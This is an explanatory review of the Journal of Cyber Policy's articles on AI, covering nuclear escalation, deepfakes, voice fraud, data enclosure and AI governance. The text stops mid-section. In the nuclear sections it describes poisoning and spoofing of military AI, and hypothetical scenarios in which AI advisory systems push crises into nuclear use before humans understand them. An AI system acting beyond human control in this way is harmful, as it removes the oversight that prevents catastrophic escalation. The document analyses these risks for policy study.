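# The Journal of Cyber Policy and its articles on artificial intelligence

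## What the journal is, and how much of it is about AI

The *Journal of Cyber Policy* is a peer-reviewed journal on the politics, law and security of the internet. Chatham House, an international affairs institute in London, runs it, and Taylor & Francis publishes it. Its first issue is dated January 2016. "Cyber policy" means public decisions about the security, use and governance of computer networks, from cybercrime law to military operations. A small share of the journal is about artificial intelligence. Between 2016 and early 2026, ten articles had AI in their titles, and six of them appeared in a single issue in 2025.

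### Founding and scope

Chatham House, formally the Royal Institute of International Affairs, is an independent policy institute whose staff regularly brief government officials and legislators. It announced the journal on 2 July 2015 together with Routledge, part of Taylor & Francis. In the announcement, *Connecting the digital divides* (2015), Chatham House wrote that cyber security had topped the priorities at the previous week's annual dialogue between the United States and China, which would have been unthinkable fifteen years earlier. It added that energy grids and satellites now depended on networks, and that people had "barely started to understand how to govern this new order".

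The journal was meant for decision-makers in government and business as well as scholars. Patricia Lewis, then the institute's research director for international security and one of the journal's first co-editors, promised work that would be "practically relevant as well as academically rigorous". Chatham House's *Connecting the digital divides* lists the nine topics planned for the first issue, including cybercrime, who owns the internet, the safety of critical infrastructure, and the next billion people to come online. AI was not among them, which was not unusual for 2015.

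More surprisingly, AI was still missing from the official scope ten years later. In September 2025, nearly three years after the release of ChatGPT, the *About this journal* page of the Journal of Cyber Policy listed the topics of particular interest as cyber warfare, cybercrime, internet governance, internet access, society's growing dependence on digital connections, the balance between privacy and national security, and "emerging technologies such as autonomous weapons and quantum computing". The journal's home page had the same wording in August 2024. In June 2026, Chatham House's page for the journal listed only cybercrime, internet governance and emerging technologies. A manuscript on AI would still fit easily under "emerging technologies".

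### How an article gets in, and who can read it

The journal takes research articles of 8,000 words, practitioner articles of 4,000 words, and book reviews. It also runs interviews, including one in 2025 with Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Peer review is double-blind, so authors and referees do not know each other's identities.

The shorter practitioner format exists partly to bring in people who have never written an academic paper. In *Introduction From the editor* (2024), the editorial team said it had recently distinguished the two kinds of article more clearly. When a manuscript does not work as research, the editors may now suggest recasting it as a practitioner piece instead of rejecting it. The team had also started a mentorship scheme for scholars from under-represented groups, which drew 38 applications for three places, and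 had commissioned more book reviews after almost 100 people answered a social media call for reviewers.

The editors fill some issues with good manuscripts that have already arrived, and for others they choose a theme and publish a call for papers. Chatham House's *Journal of Cyber Policy call for papers 2021-22* (2021) was for work on digital technology in emerging economies, and its suggested topics included 5G, cyber diplomacy and international data flows. The journal's *World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) +20* call in 2024 covered the UN summit of 2003–2005 that created the Internet Governance Forum, and the question of who should run the internet's shared infrastructure in future.

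Another 2024 call for papers, the Journal of Cyber Policy's *Emerging technologies and cybersecurity*, does mention AI, but only briefly. Its introduction has one sentence on how AI and large language models (the systems behind chatbots) could change the way academia operates. The only specific technology in its thirteen suggested themes is cryptocurrency.

As of September 2025, the Journal of Cyber Policy reported an acceptance rate of 34%, an average wait of 104 days for a first decision, and 123,000 downloads and views a year. In June 2026, Chatham House's page listed more than 210,000 downloads since the journal's launch in 2016, a total the journal would pass in under two years at the annual rate. The figures differ partly because the annual one includes views as well as downloads. The Chatham House total is probably also old, because the page still used the name "Twitter", which the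 platform dropped in 2023.

The journal is hybrid open access, meaning that it sells subscriptions but makes single articles free to read if their authors choose open access. These authors may have to pay an article publishing charge unless their university or funder has an agreement with Taylor & Francis. Everything else requires a subscription, including *Call for articles* (Hakmeh, 2025), the one-page call for a tenth-anniversary issue, even though it is addressed to outsiders.

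Under the journal's disclaimer, the opinions in every article belong to its authors, and neither Chatham House nor Taylor & Francis endorses them. This matters because the journal has a think tank's name attached. For example, the political scientist Milton Mueller argues in the journal that artificial general intelligence is an illusion, but Chatham House took no position on that claim by publishing it.

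An issue's cover date can also be half a year or more earlier than the date an article in it appeared, which is a long time in AI. The issue labelled September 2023 has an editorial that went online on 17 June 2024, in which the editorial team admitted to difficulties in getting that volume's three issues out on time. The AI issue of 2025 is dated May, but the Georgia Institute of Technology lists Mueller's article in it, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), as a December publication.

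### The editors

The 2015 announcement named Caroline Baylon of Chatham House as editor, with Lewis and Emily Taylor as co-editors. But Taylor signed the introduction to the first issue, and she edited the journal for most of its first decade. Chatham House describes her as an associate fellow of its International Security Programme and the chief executive of Oxford Information Labs, a technology company. Her co-editor, Joyce Hakmeh, led the institute's work on cyber policy and signed the editorials of the last two issues of 2025. Hakmeh became deputy director of the programme but has since left Chatham House, and Taylor's company has announced her as a senior associate.

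In September 2025, Lewis chaired the editorial board. Most of its members were academics, but the board also included a policy director at WhatsApp and an analyst at the British foreign ministry. No member was listed as affiliated with an organisation devoted mainly to AI.

Tim Stevens became editor with the January 2026 issue, ten years after the first. He signed its editorial, and the issue also includes "The long view", his conversation with the former editors, Taylor and Hakmeh. EconPapers' *Journal of Cyber Policy* listing still named Taylor as editor in October 2026. Stevens is Professor of International Security in the Department of War Studies at King's College London. His university profile, *Professor Tim Stevens*, lists his interests as cybersecurity, cyberwarfare, cyber risk, international political sociology, and science and technology studies. He had written for the journal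 before, including a 2021 article on the strategic consequences of digital espionage. His background suggests continuity with the journal's older subjects more than a turn towards AI, although an editor's own research is weak evidence of what he will accept.

### Counting the AI articles

RePEc, an open index of research in economics and related fields, lists the contents of every issue. The count below treats an article as being about AI if its title contains "AI", "AGI" or "artificial intelligence". The total number of items includes editorials, interviews and book reviews, but these do not count as articles. The count excludes articles published online ahead of an issue.

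| Volumes | Years | Items of all kinds | Articles with AI in the title |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–3 | 2016–2018 | 86 | 0 |
| 4 | 2019 | 31 | 1 |
| 5 | 2020 | 27 | 3 |
| 6–9 | 2021–2024 | 116 | 0 |
| 10 | 2025 | 30 | 6 |
| 11, issue 1 | 2026 | 13 | 0 |
| Total | | 303 | 10 |

That is about one item in thirty. RePEc lists no AI titles from the first issue up to the middle of 2019. As of October 2026, EconPapers showed no second issue for that year, so the series ends for now with Stevens's first issue.

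The rule is crude and undercounts the journal's work on AI. A 2021 article on how people perceive bias in newsfeed algorithms deals with a topic closely related to AI, and a 2023 article on Facebook's moderation of posts in Bangla very likely does too, but neither has the word in its title. A count based on full texts would be higher, but it would probably still show the most striking feature of the table, the gap from 2021 to 2024. The journal published 116 items in those years, and the only one with AI in its title was a three-page review of the book *Atlas of AI*. ChatGPT came out in the middle of this period, and governments around the world began to argue about how to regulate such systems.

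The four early articles have little in common beyond AI. James Johnson wrote in 2019 about AI, cyber weapons and the risk of military escalation. In 2020 Cameran Ashraf wrote about the rights to assembly and association, Christopher Whyte wrote about deepfakes (recordings that AI has made or altered to pass as real), and Jacob Dexe and Ulrik Franke compared the national AI policies of the Nordic countries. The four articles appeared in three different issues, among articles on other subjects.

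The second issue of 2025 seems to have been planned around AI. Apart from the editorial, an interview and two book reviews, every piece has AI in its title. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger opens with a four-page essay on AI governance. Brenden Kuerbis writes about the fencing-off of training data, Dennis Murphy about the export of AI chips, and Mueller about artificial general intelligence. Kobby Barda, Nava Shaked and Ilia Murtazashvili compare kinds of soft law, meaning standards and voluntary commitments without legal force, and Anton Sobolev covers voice fraud. These pieces cannot all have come from the call for papers on emerging technologies, because manuscripts were due by 22 November 2024 and Murphy writes about the aftermath of a US export rule from January 2025.

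### What fills the other pages

Most of the journal is about how states behave on computer networks and who runs those networks. The themed issues show this best. A 2018 issue has nine articles on industrial policy for cybersecurity, covering China, Japan, Taiwan, the European Union, France, Finland, Britain and the United States. A 2020 issue is about the concentration of internet services in a few large companies. A 2021 issue covers the UN talks on cyber norms, the rules of conduct that governments are supposed to observe online. A 2023 issue is about the domain name system, which turns website names into network addresses.

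The second issue of 2024 is typical of how the editors can cover a negotiation while it is under way. It centres on the UN convention on cybercrime, the first attempt at a binding UN treaty on a cyber issue. Tatiana Tropina writes about the danger of overlooking human rights in the treaty, Arun Sukumar and Arindrajit Basu about how China and Russia used the talks, and Ian Tennant and Ana Paula Oliveira about lessons from earlier UN conventions. Three more articles deal with ransomware, the crime of locking up a victim's data and demanding payment. Alexander Seger wrote about the treaty in 2025, by then known as the Hanoi Convention.

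Capacity building, one of these staple subjects, is the work of helping governments, often poorer ones, to develop their own cyber defences. Counting titles by the same rule, the journal has published nine articles on cybersecurity or cyber-diplomacy capacity and ten on AI, so AI is not especially rare. The nine capacity articles appeared in nine separate issues between 2017 and 2026, so later authors could take up and dispute what earlier ones had written in the journal. The ten on AI appeared in only four issues, with a gap of more than four years in the middle, which has given authors little chance to develop a running argument about AI there.

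The January 2026 issue returned to the journal's usual subjects, with articles on the day when quantum computers can break today's encryption, the cost of economic espionage, malware that wipes data, and what people who want to control cyber weapons could learn from the control of chemical weapons. Seyed Ramin Ghorashi and Hamid Jamali map the trends and themes of cybersecurity policy as a field. The issue reveals little about Stevens's plans, since many of the manuscripts were probably in review before he arrived.

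Citations are a rough measure of the early AI articles' reach. CitEc, which counts citations among the papers in RePEc, lists about 200 to the journal's entire output up to 2024. The most cited article, on blockchain for social purposes, had 21. Whyte's piece on deepfakes had four, the Nordic comparison three and Johnson's article one, while Ashraf's was not among the fifty most cited. CitEc undercounts citations to these articles because it works mainly from economics papers, and most people who write about nuclear escalation or disinformation publish elsewhere. Its ranking therefore also favours subjects that interest economists, such as blockchain and insurance.

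## AI in nuclear crises, disinformation and fraud

The journal's first article with AI in its title, *The AI-cyber nexus* (Johnson, 2019), is about how a nuclear war might start. Johnson argues that AI will make cyber attacks on nuclear forces more effective and so raise the risk of inadvertent escalation, in which one side's deliberate act has an effect on the other that it did not intend. He thinks two existing trends make this more likely. Wars are getting faster, which leaves less time to work out what an adversary is doing. States are also co-mingling nuclear and non-nuclear weapons, which share bases, sensors and communications, so an attack on one can look like an attack on the other.

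According to his institute's summary, *The Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (2019), Johnson expected military AI to be "far more prosaic" than popular culture suggests. He did not expect AI to take control of missiles, and mainly worried that armed forces would misjudge its limits. Milton Mueller, who is sceptical of AGI, also sees rivalry between states as the realistic AI danger.

### From an intrusion to a nuclear alert

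Johnson soon wrote up the argument for a wider audience with Eleanor Krabill in *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons* (2020). Breaking into a well-defended network and staying there unnoticed takes a lot of skilled labour, but they argue that machine learning can automate the search for weaknesses, so attackers need fewer people and less expertise. One of their examples is a nuclear-powered submarine, which is hard to reach at sea but exposed when it docks for maintenance. AI also gives attackers new targets, because they can corrupt the data from which a military system learns ("data poisoning") or feed false inputs to a system already in use ("spoofing").

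AI can also help defenders by flagging unusual activity on a network, finding flaws in code, and picking out fragments that resemble known malware, which helps identify the attacker. But Johnson and Krabill think the overall effect is bad, partly because every AI system a military adds to its defences is another system an adversary can manipulate.

A cyber intrusion can set off a nuclear crisis when conventional and nuclear systems are co-mingled. For example, a state might break into an enemy's early-warning network to gain an advantage in a conventional war, but the same network also warns of nuclear attack. In the early stages, the victim cannot tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing a strike. If it fears for its nuclear forces, it may put them on high alert, or feel pressure to use them before it loses them. The intruder then sees the alert and draws its own conclusions. The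 victim also has little time to decide. When American early-warning systems detect a possible incoming attack, staff have under three minutes to judge whether it is real. This is inadvertent escalation in the strict sense, because deliberate spying causes a nuclear alarm that the intruder did not intend.

Johnson and Krabill's two fictional scenarios fit the term less well. In the first, State A wants to start a conflict between States B and C. Its hackers make a deepfake of B's commanders planning a surprise attack on C and leak it into the AI systems that C uses to analyse intelligence. C believes it and escalates, and B retaliates. Johnson and Krabill accept that this escalation is deliberate. In the second, which they call accidental, A tricks B's target-recognition software into treating an airliner as a military target, and B's human supervisors do not catch the error in time.

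The deepfake plot works only if the fake is convincing and reaches C's systems, C's analysts fail to detect it, C's leaders act on it, and B responds with force instead of a denial. Making a convincing fake is now easy, and getting it into C's systems is at least plausible. But Johnson and Krabill give little reason to expect that C's analysts would fail to check the recording against satellite images or intercepted messages. The three-minute deadline does not make this failure more likely, because it applies to warnings of an attack already on its way. A government with a recording of a plot would usually have hours or days to check it.

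### How much of this is evidence

The technical steps have the most support. Johnson and Krabill cite reports of successful attacks on early-warning systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. They also cite open sources suggesting that Chinese analysts would see any intrusion into China's nuclear command network as highly escalatory, even if the intruder only wanted to spy. Russian analysts tended to regard their own network as isolated and fairly safe. The danger therefore probably varies a lot between pairs of rivals.

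The rest is mostly conjecture, and Johnson and Krabill themselves wrote that AI's effect on nuclear security "remains largely theoretical". Lindsay (2019) thought that the difficulty of gaining remote access to nuclear command systems and covertly controlling them "cannot be overstated", but that attempts could cause confusion and miscalculation in a crisis.

The research has not settled much since then. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, complains that far too much of the literature rests on "unfounded hypotheses" about what cyber attackers can do and how nuclear decision-makers would respond. Scholars disagree about whether entangled networks make rivals more careful or open paths to a war that nobody wants. Still, Schneider argues that entanglement and complexity raise the risk of inadvertent escalation, and that the most dangerous attacks exploit leaders' trust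 in their data. This supports Johnson's concern with data poisoning and spoofing more than his concern with speed.

### The 2025 version

In April 2025 Johnson restated his case in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, a policy note for a commission on military AI that the Dutch government had launched. He still worries about speed and misperception, but he barely mentions hackers and now sees the danger in the AI systems that each side uses to advise its own commanders.

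The note has two scenarios about Taiwan. In one, the "2030 Flash War", which Johnson adapted from his earlier article *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2022), a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an unmanned Chinese vessel. China's AI systems interpret the collision as a provocation and recommend sending drones and mobilising missile defences. Taiwan's systems treat this as aggression and automatically deploy coastal missile batteries. A limited nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours.

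In this scenario, Johnson names only China and Taiwan as parties, but Taiwan has no nuclear weapons. A nuclear exchange needs a second nuclear power, presumably the United States, and Johnson leaves out its decision to join, which would be the most important one in the crisis. In the other scenario, a Chinese invasion, an American ship's AI system mistakes a reconnaissance swarm for an attack and fires first. China's systems then recommend a limited nuclear demonstration, which goes ahead before the people in charge fully understand what is happening. The scenario assumes that a government would let a nuclear decision proceed before its leaders fully understood the situation, which is the main point in dispute.

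Johnson cites one piece of evidence, a 2022 wargame at the Center for a New American Security in which escalation over Taiwan spiralled because each side crossed red lines it did not know about. That is evidence that people misread each other, with or without AI. *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare*, which Johnson published in 2024, described such fiction as a way to prepare for change "but not predict" it. This seems right, but in the 2025 note he writes that the scenarios "demonstrate" how AI can speed up escalation beyond human control, which seems too strong a claim to base on fiction.

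His remedies are easier to accept than his scenarios. They include safety standards for military AI, several human confirmations before any high-stakes action, and arms control agreements that restrict fully autonomous systems in nuclear operations. Such limits were missing in at least the United States, where the Federation of American Scientists found no government guidance that would limit the use of AI in nuclear command (FAS (2025)). The federation also warned that nobody had properly tested the assumptions behind the push to adopt AI, including that it would reduce decision time.

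### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

Johnson's forecasts about cyber attacks have held up so far, while his forecasts about nuclear crises remain untested. On 3 November 2026, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had seen a surge in the discovery of software flaws but no matching rise in their exploitation. But three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

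The attackers used AI agents, often running on cheap open models, in software that security professionals had built to test their own defences. The best-known of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October. The agents were faster, more thorough and cheaper at scale than people working without them. But the NCSC found that the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and said that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks.

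This is close to what Johnson and Krabill predicted when they wrote that machine speed could let "even a low-skilled attacker" through an adversary's defences. The NCSC had been more cautious in an earlier assessment of the years to 2027, when it expected that in the near term only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations.

The "nothing new" finding may not last. On 1 December, in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh warned that progress in frontier models had changed the risk for all organisations. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), he was responding to two AI models solving the hardest hacking test of the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The test network had no planted flaw, so the models had to find their own way in. A test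 network is not a nuclear command system, but Lindsay's point about the difficulty of access is weaker than it was in 2019.

One of the November findings complicates Johnson's case. He and Krabill wrote that AI-enhanced attacks on nuclear systems would be "almost impossible to detect" in time, but the NCSC found that current AI agents are noisy and easy to detect, although future tools may be stealthier. This noise makes it less likely that an attacker could corrupt an early-warning system, which requires stealth. But a government may panic when it detects an intrusion, so cheap, clumsy and frequent attacks could make it more likely that someone mistakes espionage for the start of a war. According to the FBI, both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, which adds to this risk.

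### What cyber attacks achieve, and whether treaties can limit them

So far, governments have not reacted to cyber attacks in the way Johnson fears. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that his agency had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* gives his estimate that about three quarters involved states. That is roughly 150 suspected state attacks on the infrastructure of a nuclear power, and Britain did not go to war over any of them. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Cyber Wars That Weren't* finds that cyber attacks during recent wars, some involving nuclear powers, did not cause escalation.

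The journal returned to the effects of cyber attacks in January 2026 with Alexis Rapin's *Death by a thousand bytes?*, which assesses the strategic effects of wipers, programs that destroy data instead of stealing it or holding it for ransom. Wipers are a good test of those effects because a victim can hardly mistake one for espionage. Other evidence suggests that such attacks do harm but achieve little. Wilde, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, concludes that Russia's relentless cyber attacks on Ukraine achieved no clear battlefield or political aim and even backfired by rallying Ukrainians and their supporters abroad. Johansmeyer, in *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes*, puts the cost of catastrophic attacks by states at $40 billion over 26 years, or about $1.5 billion a year worldwide, which is small next to the cost of almost any war.

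If wipers achieve little, that weakens the broad claim that cyber weapons are powerful instruments of war. It weakens Johnson's argument less, because his mechanism depends on what the victim believes, so an intrusion that breaks nothing could still set off a nuclear alert. Wipers also give his argument some support. In *Shamoon Strikes Stryker*, Otto concludes from an Iranian attack on the American medical technology company Stryker that modern attacks spread to whoever is connected to the network. Attackers often do not control where the damage stops, and inadvertent escalation begins with unintended damage. The peaceful record is reassuring about everyday attacks, but it cannot rule out a rare disaster during a nuclear crisis.

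The article in the same issue on cyber weapons and chemical arms control, by Anja-Liisa Gonsior, Helene Pleil and Christian Reuter, quotes the phrase "Difficult but possible" in its title. In *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control*, Thomas Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter (2023) had already used interviews with experts to study the obstacles to cyber arms control. They mention in the appendix that they also used the interviews for a second project comparing chemical and cyber weapons, which probably led to the 2026 article.

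According to a summary by the German science news service idw, the earlier study found that governments cannot ban computers or USB sticks the way they can ban nuclear weapons. Inspectors cannot count cyber weapons, the technology changes faster than negotiators can work, and private companies own much of it. In an older comparison with the chemical and biological treaties, Brown and Friedman write that an advanced cyber warfare base could look like a student dormitory. Chemical weapons are a better model than nuclear ones because many dangerous chemicals also have peaceful uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose.

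AI makes a ban on the weapons themselves even less realistic. Artex and its rivals are security-testing tools, and they run on general-purpose models that anyone can download. This weakens the part of Johnson's 2025 programme that relies on extending arms control to AI. A promise between governments to keep out of each other's nuclear command systems looks more achievable, because it would not require counting weapons. Governments would still struggle to verify it, but it would address the intrusions that worry Johnson most.

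### Deepfakes with and without hackers

Christopher Whyte's *Deepfake news* (2020) is a useful corrective to the deepfake scenario, although it is not about nuclear weapons. Whyte distinguishes two uses of the technology. Deepfakes can be mass-produced and become a regular part of public debate, which makes it harder for people to judge where information comes from and whether to believe it. An attacker can also tailor a deepfake for use with a cyber operation, for example by planting it among genuine stolen documents. The two uses reinforce each other, because a targeted fake works better on a public that no longer knows what to trust.

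Whyte calls deepfakes "an evolution" more than a revolution in disinformation. He thinks the speed and scale at which people can make reasonably good fakes, combined with the many media channels for spreading them, pose a greater threat than a perfect forgery.

He wants policymakers to understand both uses before they act, and each calls for a different response. Labels and platform rules may help with the flood of ordinary fakes but do little against an attacker who breaks into a trusted channel. The useful defences there are network security and a fast, credible denial. European law tends to favour labels and platform rules. *The Deepfake Blindspot in AI Governance* (Ntow, 2025), a student essay on a London School of Economics blog, criticises the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act for treating deepfakes mainly as a matter of disclosure and distribution.

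The evidence from politics mostly favours Whyte's "evolution". According to *AI Tech Evolution Poses Rising Business and Political Risks*, an overview by the law firm Steptoe, China and Iran made deepfakes for the 2020 US election but never released them. In March 2022 hackers broke into a television station's website and posted a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender, the same combination of deepfake and intrusion that Whyte had described. Zelensky quickly denied it, and Ukraine fought on. Johnson's *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (2023) argues that deepfakes and false-flag cyber operations amplified the nuclear rhetoric of that war. They may have, but this is far less serious than the retaliatory strike in his scenario.

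The damage to trust is harder to measure. Ntow describes the "liar's dividend", the ability to dismiss genuine evidence by claiming it is fake. A politician can do this even if no one has made a deepfake, so counting the fake videos in an election would not capture this damage.

### Voice fraud

Deepfakes have done their clearest damage in crime. Anton Sobolev's *The last call for authenticity* (2025) is about how AI is reshaping voice fraud. Of the journal's ten AI articles, it is the only one about ordinary crime, judging by the titles on EconPapers.

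SmarterArticles' *The Three-Second Theft* (2026) describes a case of this fraud in Florida. Sharon Brightwell, a retiree, heard what she took for her daughter crying on the phone and saying that she had hit a pregnant woman with her car. Her daughter had in fact been at work all morning. A man posing as a lawyer then asked for $15,000 in cash as bail and told Brightwell not to tell the bank what it was for. She handed the money to a courier within the hour.

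This kind of fraud does not fit neatly into Whyte's two categories, because the fake was tailored to one woman but the method is cheap enough to use on thousands of people. In 2020 it was reasonable to associate tailored fakes with serious operations against important targets, but now they are worth making to defraud anyone with some savings.

The size of the losses is uncertain. In April 2026 the FBI counted AI-enabled fraud as a separate category for the first time in the 26 years of its internet crime report, according to SmarterArticles. Huffman (2026), in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, reports more than 22,000 complaints that mention AI, and Sohail (2026), in *Scammers Are Weaponizing AI For Their Nefarious Goals*, reports US consumer losses of close to $1 billion. But Ntow cites estimates from the consultancy Deloitte of $12.3 billion in the United States in 2023, rising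 to $40 billion by 2027.

Those figures differ by more than a factor of ten. Totals based on complaints are bound to be too low, since many victims never report the crime and others do not realise that AI was involved. Deloitte's number is an estimate and its $40 billion is a projection, so neither should carry much weight. None of these totals covers voice cloning alone, because scammers also use AI for fake videos and written messages. In the largest single loss in these accounts, criminals used fake voice and video to impersonate executives of the engineering company Arup and took $25 million from the company in Hong Kong.

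The voice expert in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) recommends a family safe word, because a familiar voice lowers people's defences. Huffman suggests calling the person yourself, which would have saved Brightwell her money. Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud* reports that teaching people how realistic AI voices have become protects them better than traditional warnings do.

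This advice works only if a frightened person remembers it at the right moment. Data & Society's *Deepfake Financial Fraud* argues that responsibility should shift from individuals to institutions. The Florida case supports this view. The scammers told Brightwell not to tell the bank why she was withdrawing the money, presumably because they thought a question from the cashier could stop the fraud.

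## What AI governance should govern: outputs, markets, chips and data

Making banks responsible for voice fraud would govern one harmful use of AI. *Of forests and trees in AI governance*, a short 2025 essay by Mayer-Schönberger, addresses a broader question by distinguishing three things that people in the West mean by "AI governance". It opens the journal issue that contains Sobolev's article on voice fraud.

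AI governance most often means judging what AI systems produce. For example, if a bank's software turns down most loan applicants from one neighbourhood, a regulator may ask whether the result is fair. Mayer-Schönberger thinks this concern drove the EU's AI Act but has little to do with AI itself, since a prejudiced loan officer raises the same problem.

The second meaning is regulating digital markets, for example by forcing a dominant platform to share data with its competitors. On this view, AI governance continues a decades-old debate about the internet, where data and processing power often made large companies larger.

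The third meaning is about how people decide. A doctor who sees a program's diagnosis before examining the patient may reach a different conclusion from one who sees it afterwards, so whoever designs the hospital's software already shapes medical decisions. At an October 2024 workshop in Atlanta, Mayer-Schönberger said that people worry about AI because they fear losing control of their decisions. He proposed "guardrails", which are nudges built into infrastructure and softer than orders from above. But the Internet Governance Project's *AI Governance Workshop Summary* (2024) notes that participants said little about where the guardrails would come from. This is a serious gap because whoever sets a nudge has power over the decision.

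Mayer-Schönberger criticizes the first meaning, arguing that regulators expect near perfection from machines but accept much less from people, which keeps flawed human decisions in place. His objection is fair when the choice is between one program and one person, but a single model may decide loan applications for a whole country, while a prejudiced loan officer affects only one branch. That difference in scale is a reason to hold the model to a higher standard. He also suspects that words such as "fair" and "responsible" are popular because they are vague enough for groups with very different aims to adopt.

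Most of the journal's AI articles outside security fit the first two meanings. Judging by the titles, no other article in the 2025 issue is mainly about how people decide. James Johnson's later work on AI systems that advise military commanders would belong in that category, though.

### Two early articles on rights and national policy

In 2020, Cameran Ashraf wrote about the rights to assembly and association, which protect people's freedom to meet, protest and form groups. AI can affect these rights. For example, if the police can use facial recognition to identify everyone at a demonstration, some people will stay at home, even if the software never makes a mistake. Checking only whether its outputs are accurate would miss this harm.

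The title of Jacob Dexe and Ulrik Franke's Nordic comparison, from the same year, includes the phrase "doing well by doing good", which refers to the hope that ethical AI would also be good business.

Both articles predate the EU's AI Act of 2024, Europe's first general law on AI. The Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for cases such as terrorist threats and missing people. It also binds companies in Denmark, Finland and Sweden, whereas a national strategy could only encourage them.

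### AI as part of an older digital ecosystem

Mayer-Schönberger cites Milton Mueller for the market view. Mueller (2024) argues in *Rethinking AI Governance*, a companion to his article in the journal, that "AI" is not a useful name for what is to be governed. He says the label covers many machine learning applications, all running on a worldwide system of distributed computing. He calls this system the digital ecosystem and divides it into computing devices, networks, data and software.

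Mueller supports his claim that AI is not new with three short case studies. He says they show that large machine-learning applications have existed since the rise of the internet and raised the same policy concerns that people now have about AI. He then identifies which parts of the ecosystem each of five recent proposals to govern AI would need to control. He concludes that real authority over AI capabilities requires control of all four parts, so "governing AI" would mean total control of distributed computing. He would rather regulate specific applications.

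The history is useful, but it proves less than Mueller wants. Old components can produce new problems when they become cheap or capable enough. The AI agents behind this autumn's cyber attacks exploit familiar weaknesses with the usual kinds of tools, but British officials still thought the change in speed and cost called for a warning.

The claim about total control is more interesting because it can be tested against events. If Mueller is right, a government that tries to control AI through one part of the ecosystem will fail and then try to control another. The disputes over data and chips are good test cases.

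### Fencing off data

Brenden Kuerbis applies the market view to training data in *Data enclosure in generative AI* (2025). Data enclosure means using contracts, paywalls or technical blocks to restrict data that used to be openly available, so that AI developers must pay for it or go without.

The idea of data enclosure began with platforms. Kuerbis and Mueller (2022), in *Exploring the role of data enclosure in the digital political economy*, used the term for service providers that start keeping more information about their users' activity to themselves. With generative AI, newspapers and other websites have begun to restrict access to their content too. The effect on competition is harder to predict in their case, because a newspaper that blocks an AI company is usually the weaker party, whereas a platform that encloses data is often shutting out weaker rivals.

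The Internet Governance Project, the Georgia Tech research group where Kuerbis works, summarises three mechanisms from the 2024 workshop version of his article:

- Websites can use technical protocols such as robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers (programs that copy web pages) what to leave alone.
- They can sign licensing agreements with AI companies.
- Intermediaries can collect content from many sites and sell access to it.

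The workshop paper also speculated that internet service companies would enforce these arrangements. On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare, which by some estimates serves 20% of websites, announced that it would block known AI crawlers by default and build a marketplace for paid access. Cloudflare can refuse to deliver pages to crawlers that ignore robots.txt. It complained that AI platforms take content and send back up to 750 times fewer visitors than search engines do. The paper's prediction was good, although Cloudflare had already offered its customers an optional block in 2024.

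Kuerbis's colleagues think the marketplace could help smaller AI companies. A start-up could buy data it would never manage to negotiate for, and large companies could no longer copy everything for free. But Kuerbis's colleagues also warn that Cloudflare could itself become a gatekeeper, since it would both enforce the blocks and run the market.

Private licensing deals probably have the opposite effect. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) points out that negotiating and auditing a large deal takes specialists and capital that small AI companies lack. A single multi-year contract can also tie up decades of news reporting or scientific literature. Even a formally non-exclusive deal can give one company earlier or cheaper access. How the data is sold matters a great deal, because a start-up can afford to pay by the page but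 cannot outbid the largest companies for a whole archive. It also has to pay for pages that older companies may have copied before the blocks were in place.

Researchers still disagree about how much of a barrier data is to new AI companies. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, argues that different types of data reinforce one another and strengthen established companies at every stage, from training a model to improving it in use. Truth on the Market's *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (2026) calls fears of scarcity and monopoly overstated, because a cost only matters for competition law if it keeps rivals out for good. There is some support for this view, since the Chinese company DeepSeek built a highly competitive model partly with synthetic (software-generated) data. But synthetic data cannot replace current news, so enclosure may matter more for products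 that answer questions about current events than for training a capable model.

The best evidence on how platforms enclose data comes from a study of 279 platforms' terms of use by Maayan Perel, Ohad Somech and Niva Elkin-Koren. The Berkman Klein Center's *Data enclosure by digital platforms* (2026) reports their finding that privacy regulation had made enclosure easier. Platforms limited outsiders' access to data while expanding their own freedom to use it and share it with partners. Rules meant to protect users have also protected platforms from competitors, which is a reason to doubt that more regulation will open up the market.

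Contributors to the journal's AI issue disagree about the remedy. Kuerbis's group thinks that property rights, contracts and markets can solve some of these problems without slow regulation or costly lawsuits. Mayer-Schönberger (2025), in *Why Data Should Be Shared*, wants laws that mandate access to data, and argues that breaking up large platforms would treat only the symptoms. Fagan (2026) offers a test that could help choose between these approaches. His conditions for legal intervention include that owners would rationally withdraw their content if nobody paid them, and that voluntary licensing fails because deals are too costly or difficult to make. The first condition already seems to hold for many publishers. The second would no longer hold if there were a working marketplace, so the case for intervention depends partly on whether Cloudflare's plan succeeds.

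### Chips after the diffusion framework

Dennis Murphy's article is about compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. The export rule behind it, the AI diffusion framework, lasted four months.

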